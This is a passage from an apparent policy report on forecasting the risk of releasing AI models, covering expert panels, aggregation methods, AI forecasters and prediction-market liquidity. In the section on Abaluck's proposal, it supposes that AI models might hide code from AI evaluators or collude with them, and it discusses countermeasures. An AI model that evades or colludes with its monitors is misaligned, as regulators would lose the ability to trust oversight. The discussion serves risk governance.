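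Once the question is fixed, each member makes an estimate and writes down the reasons for it. Working separately at this stage stops a confident early speaker from pulling everyone towards one number. The members then compare estimates, discuss their reasons and revise. For each exercise in the pilot, they had seven and a half minutes for the initial estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for revision. The discussion was meant for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording, and the experts did not have to agree.

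Discussion can change experts' forecasts quickly. On the easiest exercise, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30%. But discussion can also produce agreement that depends on who takes part. Murray and colleagues divided the experts into two groups. On the hardest exercise, which took the fastest human team five and a half hours, the final answers were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group, and 38% and 38% in the other. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. The other group argued, in effect, that hacking exercises are tidy and isolated, whereas real malware development is messy. Neither group heard the other's argument. The mean of the five answers was 58%, although no expert gave an answer between 38% and 70%.

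Murray and colleagues conclude that more hacking exercises would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what success in an exercise implies for a real attack. They recommend trials that directly measure how much AI helps people with a realistic task.

For some harms, a panel can't safely share the reasons behind its forecasts. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. The organisers feared that written arguments about catastrophic pathogens could spread dangerous information, so they kept those questions out of the main discussion, and participants gave only numerical forecasts on them.

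Finally, the panel's organisers combine the members' answers. Once the outcome is known, they score the answers with the Brier score or another proper scoring rule, and they can use the scores to give more accurate members greater weight next time.

### Combining the answers

Experts may disagree widely about the added risk from a release, as real panels have about related risks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005%, and another quarter were at or above 1%.

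The organisers could combine the three probabilities by taking their mean, their median or the geometric mean of their odds. To calculate the geometric mean, they would convert each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiply the three odds together, take the cube root and convert the result back into a probability. The table shows the results, and how they change if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

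| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.44% | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| 0.0005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.43% | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.30% | 0.26% |

A director like Baker, whose risk threshold is 0.2%, would withhold the model after taking the mean or median of the original three forecasts, but would release it after taking the geometric mean.

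The board should use the mean if it thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which. However, a single very worried expert can then determine the result. The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts hold different pieces of evidence, because independent evidence multiplies the odds. But one expert who reports a tiny probability can drag the result down, and one who reports zero makes it zero. The median resists extreme answers in both directions, but it ignores how worried the most worried expert is, which matters if that expert knows something the others don't.

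Organisers should therefore choose the method before they see the answers. Otherwise they can pick whichever method supports the decision they prefer. The Red Book committee feared that officials would do this with methods for extrapolating from animal experiments.

### From one probability to total damage

The malware pilot covered one step of an attack. A larger follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

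Of 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine agreed to take part. Over two rounds, they worked on a single scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers meant 50 best guesses, each with a highest and lowest plausible value. An exercise like this takes weeks or months. One expert's estimate for a factor was only a third of the level without AI, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

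To cover the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas and asking each for estimates. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Errors like these compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human panel's estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

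A few high answers also dominated the human total. The mean lay above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so a board that used the mean would have seen a much higher risk than one that used the median. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. For now, they think the method is useful for showing experts which factor they disagree about.

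### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological harm

The Forecasting Research Institute ran what it called the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists. The generalists were mostly superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people, and how their estimates would change if AI models reached certain levels of ability or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

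The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median of 1.25% if AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

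These figures are the experts' forecasts of the effect of AI in general, and one release might account for little of it. If a board treated them as the effect of its own release, the added risk without the safeguards would be 0.95 percentage points. Adams, whose threshold is 1%, would release the model, and Baker would withhold it. With the safeguards, the added risk would be 0.1 percentage points, and both would release it. However, the safeguards include a law, which a company can only lobby for.

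The study's conditional forecast quickly became urgent. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This result also undermined the 0.3% baseline. A forecaster who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can't consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of passing in time, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI had passed, a consistent forecaster would have had to raise the 0.3% or decide that passing was weaker evidence of danger than it had seemed.

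A later experiment suggests that some forecasters overestimated how much such abilities would help beginners. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to do eight weeks of laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from summer 2025. Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete three core tasks involved in making a virus.

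| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, but the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups of novices wasn't either. Models have improved a great deal since that summer, so the trial is better evidence about the forecasters than about current risk. The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices, so a board can't correct a panel's forecasts simply by raising or lowering them all.

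### How accurate people and AI systems are now

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws some questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

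By July, sooner than expected, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024 and the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of later questions.

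Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared people and AI more directly by letting both enter its summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, before the contest ended, an AI system was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the cup as a case in which AI now equals or beats top human performance.

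Wilson (2026) reported on December 1, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that in a separate contest a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the team of ten, finishing about 12 points behind the professionals.

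It is less clear how well AI handles the conditional questions that a deployment decision requires. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that AI had probably improved since but was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

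AI systems may also be accurate partly because they draw on other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that predictions from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how AI forecasts compare, and the finding does not show that today's leading systems copy prices. But copying would not help a board that asks about a new model for which no market exists.

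### Why a good record does not extend to rare catastrophes

Forecasters can build a record on elections and share prices because such questions are settled every week. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 0.3%, another puts it at 1.5%, and ten years pass without one. The probability of that is 97% if the lower figure is right and 86% if the higher one is. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be only 53% confident in the lower one. They would need about 240 years without an epidemic to reach 95% confidence.

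Average scores also hide underestimates of rare risks. Forecasting 0.3% when the true probability is 1.5% worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.00014 per question. The gap that once existed between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench was more than 100 times as large. A system could therefore match the superforecasters on the benchmark while understating every rare risk by a factor of five.

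Forecasting an AI disaster may also take different skills from forecasting ordinary events. For an ordinary event, a forecaster can often start with how frequently similar events have happened and then adjust. If no AI has yet caused a disaster of that kind, the forecaster has no such frequency to start with and has to judge which chain of events could lead to it.

Parry and colleagues found that the forecasters who best predicted the laboratory trial disagreed about the larger danger. Among the 15 most accurate, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak was 0.18%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Learning the trial's result lowered the median for the whole sample only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the risk of an outbreak would roughly double. Nobody has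 been able to test how laboratory skill affects the risk of an epidemic.

People with good general forecasting records find AI particularly hard to forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. According to Alexander, top forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. AI solved one of these famous mathematics problems in November. Company leaders have an obvious interest in the decisions that follow from forecasts, but if they did best partly because they could see unreleased work, outside forecasters need better access to it.

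### Abaluck's proposal

Abaluck's June 2026 proposal would give that access to AI systems. A government agency, or an independent body under contract to it, would build several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models. These "evaluators" could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each would separately forecast how likely particular disasters were within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a laboratory went ahead with its plans. The evaluators would keep their forecasts up to date on a dashboard, which a human panel that needs weeks for one set of answers couldn't do.

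Every question would have five parts. The table breaks Abaluck's GPT-7 example into those parts and shows the dispute that each should prevent.

| Part | In the example | Dispute it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | General access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced safeguards such as identity checks for risky biology queries | Whether a limited or better-protected release counts |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people | Whether a small outbreak counts |
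| Deadline | June 1, 2029 | Whether a forecaster can keep answering "not yet" |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world | Whether deaths abroad count |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial cause | Whether a disaster that merely followed the release counts |

The last part would be the hardest to settle, because after an epidemic investigators might never learn who started it, let alone how much a chatbot had helped.

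If the forecast risk rose above a threshold, the regulator would intervene. Abaluck considers a pause on further development of frontier models the most natural response, with an extensive human audit during the pause. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Many calls for a pause lack such a condition for ending it. Using forecasts also lets a regulator act before a model has demonstrated a dangerous ability, while a capability threshold normally applies only afterward.

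Before relying on the evaluators, the agency would test them on events that happen often enough to score, such as the release dates of new models, their benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster. Evaluators might also forecast how successfully a model could persuade people to exercise or buy a product. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the code for training a small neural network run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human, and evaluators could predict how much later models would speed up larger training runs. Abaluck would compare the evaluators' accuracy with that of superforecasters and markets, and would use superforecasters' predictions alongside theirs until the evaluators were as good as the superforecasters.

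These tests could show whether inside information improves forecasts and identify an evaluator that was badly calibrated on common events. But they could not show whether a forecast of a 2% chance of catastrophe should have been 0.2%. The regulator would also lose some of the most valuable evidence by acting on the forecasts. If it stopped every release that the evaluators rated as very dangerous, nobody would find out whether those releases would have caused disasters.

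Apart from the 10% example for extinction, Abaluck doesn't specify a threshold, and grants that even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown. The threshold depends on value judgments, so no forecast can settle it. The agency would also need a rule for combining different dangers into one headline figure, and Abaluck suggests that it might use the largest risk. This could greatly understate the overall risk. With five independent dangers of 3% each, the headline figure would be 3%, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%.

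### Concealment, confidentiality and counterfactuals

A company that expects a forecast of high risk to stop its work has a reason to hide evidence. Abaluck would have auditors check that the evaluators received complete information, and would punish serious concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or deploy models, and criminal charges. This would deter a company from deleting a worrying test result. It would do less to deter a company from skipping the test, or its researchers from discussing their worries in person instead of writing them down. The regulator would have to specify which tests companies must run and which records they must keep, as well as demand access to the results and records.

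AI models might also hide code from the evaluators, or collude with them. To make this harder, Abaluck would use evaluators of different origins and keep their identities secret from the laboratories. Abaluck accepts that nobody could prevent all evasion, and says that evaluators should allow for it in their forecasts. But they have no record of undetected evasion to help them estimate how much to allow. Several evaluators could also agree because they share a blind spot, particularly if their underlying models had similar training data.

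Confidentiality is another problem. If an Anthropic model could read all of OpenAI's code, OpenAI would worry that Anthropic might learn its secrets. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators in secure facilities with no outgoing network connection. They would release only their probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator. This protects the laboratories' work reasonably well, although rivals could still infer a breakthrough from a sudden jump in one laboratory's forecast. It also prevents the exchange of reasons that helps a panel catch mistakes. Outside scientists could see that the risk had risen from 1% to 4% but not why, so they couldn't point out that an evaluator had misread an experiment. Independent reviewers with security clearance could catch some of these mistakes, but the proposal includes only review by the regulator.

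The most serious problem is that the rule applies its threshold to the total risk of disaster if a release goes ahead, rather than to the risk the release adds. Abaluck concedes that regulators would ideally use counterfactual forecasts, which estimate how much an intervention would change the risk. Suppose the threshold is 3%, and one release would raise the risk from 3.0% to 3.4% while another would raise it from 0.1% to 2.5%. The rule would stop the first release, which adds 0.4 percentage points, and allow the second, which adds 2.4.

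Requiring the model to be a necessary or substantial cause removes some of this error, because it excludes disasters in which the model played no real part. It does not exclude disasters in which attackers used GPT-7 but would otherwise have used a rival's model just as effectively. GPT-7 would be a substantial cause of such a disaster, even though withholding it would not have saved anyone.

Abaluck still prefers conditional forecasts as a warning signal, because a counterfactual forecast depends heavily on the details of the intervention. That is a good reason to start an investigation when a conditional forecast is high, but a weaker reason to use the same forecast to impose a pause and decide when it ends. By then the regulator has chosen a particular intervention and could ask the evaluators what it would achieve, though they might not answer well. According to Alexander, at least one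 company already builds causal forecasts by combining many conditional ones, but no study has measured how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

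## Prediction markets and the problem of thin trading

Unlike a forecasting panel or a set of AI systems that read a laboratory's files, a prediction market is open to anyone, so nobody has to choose who takes part. But it works only if people trade, and few people have much reason to trade on the questions behind a deployment decision.

### How trades become a forecast

Many exchanges use an order book, in which traders post offers to buy or sell a number of contracts at a stated price. Roughgarden (2016), in *Prediction Markets*, explains how this works on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange for US elections. The exchange makes a trade whenever a buyer's price is at least as high as a seller's. Suppose one person offers to buy contracts on a serious AI incident at 3 cents and another offers to sell them at 5 cents. No trade occurs until a newcomer who thinks the risk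 is 8% buys at 5 cents. Observers then read the price as a forecast of 5%.

The price need not equal the traders' average belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) considers traders who care only about expected profit and bet their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 4 cents, a dollar buys 25 "yes" contracts or about 1.04 "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so the two sides balance when 4% of the money is on "yes". If traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, a price of 4 cents means that only 4% of traders put the risk above 4%.

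In this model, a price of π is compatible with any average belief between π² and 2π − π². At a price of 4 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.16% to 7.84%. Manski points out that the range is narrow when the price is near zero, but a board with a 1% threshold would release the AI model at 0.16% and withhold it at 7.84%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that most people do not bet everything they have. If traders have logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution about risk, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other plausible attitudes to risk, and with moderate disagreement among traders, the price was typically within a percentage point of that average. The gap was largest for prices near 0% and 100%, where a one-point error matters more than it does in the middle of the range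 because it could, for example, double a forecast of 1%.

The blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's argument a red herring, because supporters of these markets claim that prices predict well, not that they measure average opinion. This defence is fair when there is a long record of outcomes to check the prices against, but rare harms do not provide such a record.

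### When nobody takes the other side

Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves, and a thin market has little of it. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes an extreme case in which a single expert has information about an event and all the other potential traders realise that they have none. Nobody will bet against the expert, so she can't trade, and the price never reflects what she knows.

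Several experts may not trade with each other either. One trader's gain is another's loss, so anyone who cares only about money should wonder why the other person wants the bet. Popular markets avoid this problem because many people bet for fun or overrate their own judgment. Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reports a survey in which a large majority of users said they had lost money, and better-informed traders profit from losses like these. Few people would bet for fun on whether an AI model will help someone make a pathogen.

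Thin trading can make a market's forecast imprecise, as it did in a market on an AI company's value. In early November 2026, traders had exchanged $319,365 of contracts on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* The site showed a chance of about 2% that the valuation would be below $1.25 trillion. A "yes" contract cost 2.4 cents and a "no" contract cost 99.4 cents, which amounts to selling "yes" at 0.6 cents. Anyone whose estimate lay between 0.6% and 2.4% had no reason to accept either offer. If these had been prices for a contract on harm from a release, a board with a 1% risk threshold could not have told from them whether the risk was above or below it.

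### A market maker that always offers a trade

Hanson's remedy is a program that will always buy or sell, at a price that moves with each trade. A sponsor covers its losses. The usual version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson set out more fully in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). The program keeps count of the contracts it has sold on each outcome. If qᵢ is the number sold on outcome i, the cost function is

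C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)),

and a trader pays whatever amount the purchase adds to C. The price of a contract on outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b).

The prices always add up to 1, so people can read them as probabilities. The sponsor sets the liquidity by choosing b. Suppose the market on a yes/no question opens at 50%. With b = $1,000, someone who buys 100 "yes" contracts pays $51.25 and moves the price to 52.5%. With b = $100, the same purchase costs $62.01 and moves the price to 73.1%.

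The sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or $693 when b is $1,000, however many people trade. C is b ln 2 before anyone trades. By the end, traders have paid the increase in C, and the sponsor owes them qᵢ dollars if outcome i happens. Since C is never less than qᵢ, the payout can't exceed what traders paid by more than b ln 2.

That limit applies to a market that opens at 50%. If the sponsor opens a market on a rare harm at 2%, the loss could reach b ln 50, or $3,912, if traders become sure of the harm before it happens. However, if 2% is the right starting estimate, the sponsor's expected loss is at most $98. This is also the most that all the traders together can expect to earn, so they have little financial incentive to improve the forecast.

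### Correcting the forecast of a rare harm

Suppose that b is $1,000, the price of a contract on a catastrophe within a year is 2 cents, and a trader has good evidence that the true risk is 1%. To bring the price down to 1 cent, the trader must buy b ln(99/49) = 703 "no" contracts for a total of b ln 2 = $693. The table compares this with the opposite correction, by a trader who finds the price at 1 cent and knows it should be 2 cents.

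| | Lowering 2% to 1% | Raising 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts bought | 703 "no" | 703 "yes" |
| Cost | $693.15 | $10.15 |
| Result if the harm occurs | Lose $693.15 | Gain $693.15 |
| Result if it does not | Gain $10.15 | Lose $10.15 |
| Expected profit if the new price is right | $3.12 | $3.91 |
| Expected profit as a share of the cost | 0.45% | 39% |

In a savings account at 4% interest, the $693 needed to lower the price would earn about $28 in a year, nearly three times the most that the trade could gain. The trader who raises the price gives up only about 40 cents in interest, and someone who wanted to alarm the board could double the forecast for about ten dollars. Errors that overstate a rare harm can therefore persist, while traders quickly correct errors that understate it.

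If everybody agrees that the risk of a harm is 1% and savings earn 4% a year, traders gain by buying a one-year "no" contract that pays $1 only if it costs less than 0.99/1.04, or 95.2 cents. The price of the harm can therefore stay as high as 4.8% for a one-year contract and about 19% for a five-year contract.

An exchange can remove this obstacle by investing the traders' stakes and paying them the interest. The better-informed trader could then profit again at a price of 2%, but an expected profit of $3.12 does not pay for much research.

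A larger subsidy would pay for research. For the same correction to earn an expected $50,000, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $16 million. The trader would then need $11 million to make the trade, and the sponsor could lose up to $63 million if the harm occurred. Raising b would not offset the lost interest, because the expected profit would still be 0.45% of the stake. A market in rare harms therefore needs both remedies, and given these sums, a board might prefer to hire a researcher directly.

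### Few people who know the answer

The people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that built it. A company could give each of 200 researchers $1,000 to trade with and let them keep whatever they had at the end. This would bring in people who know a lot but would not risk their own savings. But each could afford to correct the price from 2% to 1% only once, and those who own company stock would have a reason to push the price down regardless of what they believed.

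Companies have run internal markets on more ordinary questions. Hanson cites markets at Hewlett-Packard that forecast printer sales better than the company's official forecasts in 6 cases out of 8, even though the official forecasters could see the market prices first. Google and Microsoft later ran internal markets, and Roughgarden notes that companies generally used play money. Sales are a much easier subject for a market because the company learns the actual figures every few months.

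Letting employees trade on a public exchange would reveal their knowledge to everyone. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* favours markets on AI laboratories partly for this reason, but warns that they might leak dangerous information and enrich insiders. Insiders can also make a market thinner, because outsiders who expect to lose to them may stop trading.

### Long horizons and shorter-term proxies

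Markets on distant events can still attract heavy trading. In *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, Radde (2026) found that trading on the 2028 US presidential election had already reached $3.1 billion, more than the $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms. But news about candidates arrives every week, and traders who buy early can sell to other enthusiasts long before the vote. Someone holding a contract on an AI catastrophe in 2031 would have fewer people to sell to.

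Traders can shorten the wait by betting on an earlier outcome as a proxy for the harm, such as a model's score on a test of laboratory skills or the number of security incidents in the next six months. They get their money back quickly and build up a record. The board must then judge what the proxy implies about the harm, and the link can be weak. For example, AI matched expert virologists on a test but gave novices no detectable help in the laboratory.

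Another proxy is a later price. *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column on forecasting, suggests markets on what the price in another market will be on a given date. The column proposes them to separate a decision's effects from the circumstances in which people make it, but such a market would also let someone bet in January on the June price of a five-year contract and collect in June. The payment would depend on whether other traders had changed their minds by then, so it would reward an accurate forecast of the contract's outcome only if the June price was accurate.

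### Many conditions and cancelled trades

A board may want forecasts for many versions of its decision. With three release plans, four sets of safeguards, five harms and three deadlines, it would need 180 conditional markets, and the few informed traders would have to split their trades among them.

Hanson's combined markets let people trade on any combination of events through a single market maker. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If all of them start out equally likely, the sponsor's maximum loss is b ln 1,024, or 10 × b ln 2, the same as for ten separate markets. The sponsor therefore pays nothing extra for the combinations, though the computation can become very hard. A trader can also bet on whether an incident will occur if the system is released, without changing the price of release itself.

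However, combined markets don't create more knowledge. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes two projects that a US intelligence research agency funded. DAGGRE, which covered foreign events, had about 300 users a month and 100 questions at a time. Its successor SciCast, which covered science and technology, planned for 3,000 users and 1,000 questions. Both ratios are about three users per question. A market maker can produce a price with so few people, but the price will depend heavily on who they are.

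Cancellation is a further drawback of conditional contracts. If the board has only a 10% chance of choosing a plan, a trader who corrects the forecast for that plan has a 90% chance of getting the stake back with no profit. The expected profit of $3.12 in the earlier example falls to 31 cents. (The effect on traders' honesty is a separate problem.)

Even a trader who has already sold at a profit can't spend the money, because the exchange may have to reverse the trades. Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, proposes four contracts that the exchange never cancels. Applied to a release, they might have these prices:

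| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.9 cents | 29.1 cents |
| No release | 2.1 cents | 67.9 cents |

The chance of an incident given release is 0.9/(0.9 + 29.1), or 3%. Traders can sell any of the contracts at any time and take out their profits. But the forecast now depends on very low prices. If the contract on release and an incident costs 1.2 cents instead of 0.9, the conditional forecast rises to about 4%. Bailey also leaves open whether contracts on an option the board is unlikely to choose would be liquid enough.

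### Disasters that make the payment worthless

Someone who buys a contract on human extinction can never collect, so its price would be close to zero however likely traders thought extinction was. Smaller catastrophes cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If traders think the risk of a disaster is 4% but expect half of such disasters to destroy the exchange or the banks, they will pay only about 2 cents for a contract that pays $1.

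For a disaster that people would survive, the price can instead overstate the probability. A trader who expects to be poor after a financial collapse may pay 6 cents for a contract with an expected payout of 4 cents, as a kind of insurance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz exclude such motives from their model by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the prediction market.

Neither subsidies nor interest can fix this. The only available remedy is to have traders bet on a proxy, such as a smaller incident that would leave the exchange in business, but someone must still estimate how often small incidents lead to large ones. A low market price on an extreme disaster should not reassure a board.

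### Whether more trading means better forecasts

Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) states the standard view that more bettors make a market more accurate and notes that the early trials were all small. Hanson's 2003 diagram, which shows accuracy rising with the number of traders per question, is based on theory, not measurement.

Small markets have done fairly well. The Iowa market limits each trader to $500 and typically attracts a few thousand people. According to Hanson, its forecasts beat major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. But in 2016 it gave Hillary Clinton an 80% chance of winning the presidency, while the polling analysts at FiveThirtyEight gave her about 65%. The Hewlett-Packard result of 6 out of 8 is encouraging but weak evidence, since coin tosses would do at least that well about 14% of the time.

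Large markets can still look wrong to experts. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. By June 1 the price had fallen to 5%, with about $14 million traded, but an infectious-disease researcher still called the chance "very, very low". Forgone interest could explain part of the gap, because betting against a pandemic ties up money until the market pays out. With seven months left and savings earning 4%, the price could have stayed at 2.3% even if everyone knew the risk was zero.

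The market was closer to the expert forecast on a question with plenty of data. Polymarket traders gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record, compared with 28% in a climate scientist's projection. Neither comparison isolates the effect of trading volume, because the questions differ in many other ways. To isolate it, researchers would have to run the same question in several markets with different subsidies.

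### Where the money goes

Prediction markets now attract plenty of money. Monthly volume on the two leading exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mainly because of sports (Radde's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*). These totals exaggerate the sums at stake because they count every contract at its $1 payout, so someone who spends $20 on contracts at 2 cents adds $1,000 to the volume (Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, 2026).

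Sports made up 52.3% of volume on the two exchanges in the 30 days to late August, and cryptocurrency prices another 24.6%, according to DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?*. Science and technology together made up 0.8%, or $149 million of $17.8 billion.

Most of the heavily traded AI questions are about which company is ahead. The table combines Polymarket's figure with listings from Solflare (a cryptocurrency wallet) and Struct's market-data page *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January*.

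| Question | Volume | When recorded in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Nvidia be the largest company on June 30? | $3.33 million | June | Struct |
| Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June? | $1.97 million | June | Struct |
| When will OpenAI achieve AGI (artificial general intelligence)? | $507,000 | January | Solflare |
| What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be? | $319,000 | November | Polymarket |
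| Will an AI data-centre moratorium pass before 2027? | $132,000 | June | Struct |

None of these questions is about the harm a particular release would do. Exchanges have begun to offer markets on AI's wider effects. In August, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (Webster, 2026) announced a regulated market from the news site PYMNTS and the exchange Crypto.com on AI's impact on people and businesses.

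### Paying for markets on AI's effects

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) argue in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that prediction markets on AI's impacts will not become informative without outside money, because traders avoid thin markets and their absence keeps those markets thin. They propose that AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropists pay for the early trading. The contracts would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, as well as AI's performance on benchmarks.

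A funder could supply the liquidity by offering both to buy and to sell, and would bear the losses. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh prefer sponsorship, in which the funder pays other people to post offers that narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. The traders still risk their own money on the forecast. Once enough traders have arrived, the market might continue without the sponsor.

The proposal gives no total cost and calls the amount of sponsorship needed an open question, but Hanson's market maker allows a rough estimate. Suppose a funder opened yes/no markets at 50% on employment and wages in 50 occupations, at all three horizons. With b = $100,000, a trader who correctly moved a price from 50% to 60% would expect to make about $2,000. The funder's maximum loss on the 300 questions would be about $21 million. Covering all of the roughly 830 occupations in the official US statistics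 would raise it to about $345 million. Metaculus's tournament on AI and jobs offers $35,000 in prizes, as a staff member pointed out in reply to the proposal.

The same subsidy would buy much less information about catastrophes, the rare harms that most worry safety researchers, than about common outcomes such as job losses. With b = $100,000, a trader who correctly lowered a forecast from 2% to 1% would expect to make only $312.

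Who should pay is also unsettled. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as the price a sponsor pays for a forecast and notes that everyone else then gets the forecast free. Each laboratory would therefore rather let a competitor pay. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh think the laboratories have the strongest reason to want the information, but a laboratory that pays for the markets could choose questions unlikely to embarrass it.

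They set four tests for a good contract. People must be able to check the result objectively, the data must continue in the same form, no trader should be able to influence the outcome, and enough people must care about the question to trade on it. A contract on whether AI "caused" something fails the first test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Abaluck's question about whether GPT-7 would cause a disaster fails for the same reason.

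Official employment figures pass the first three tests, and Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh hope sponsorship would help with the fourth. But if no trader can move a national statistic, a single model release will seldom move it much either. The market price could help a board predict the economy in which it will release a model, but would reveal very little about the release's effects.

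## Evidence on manipulating prediction markets

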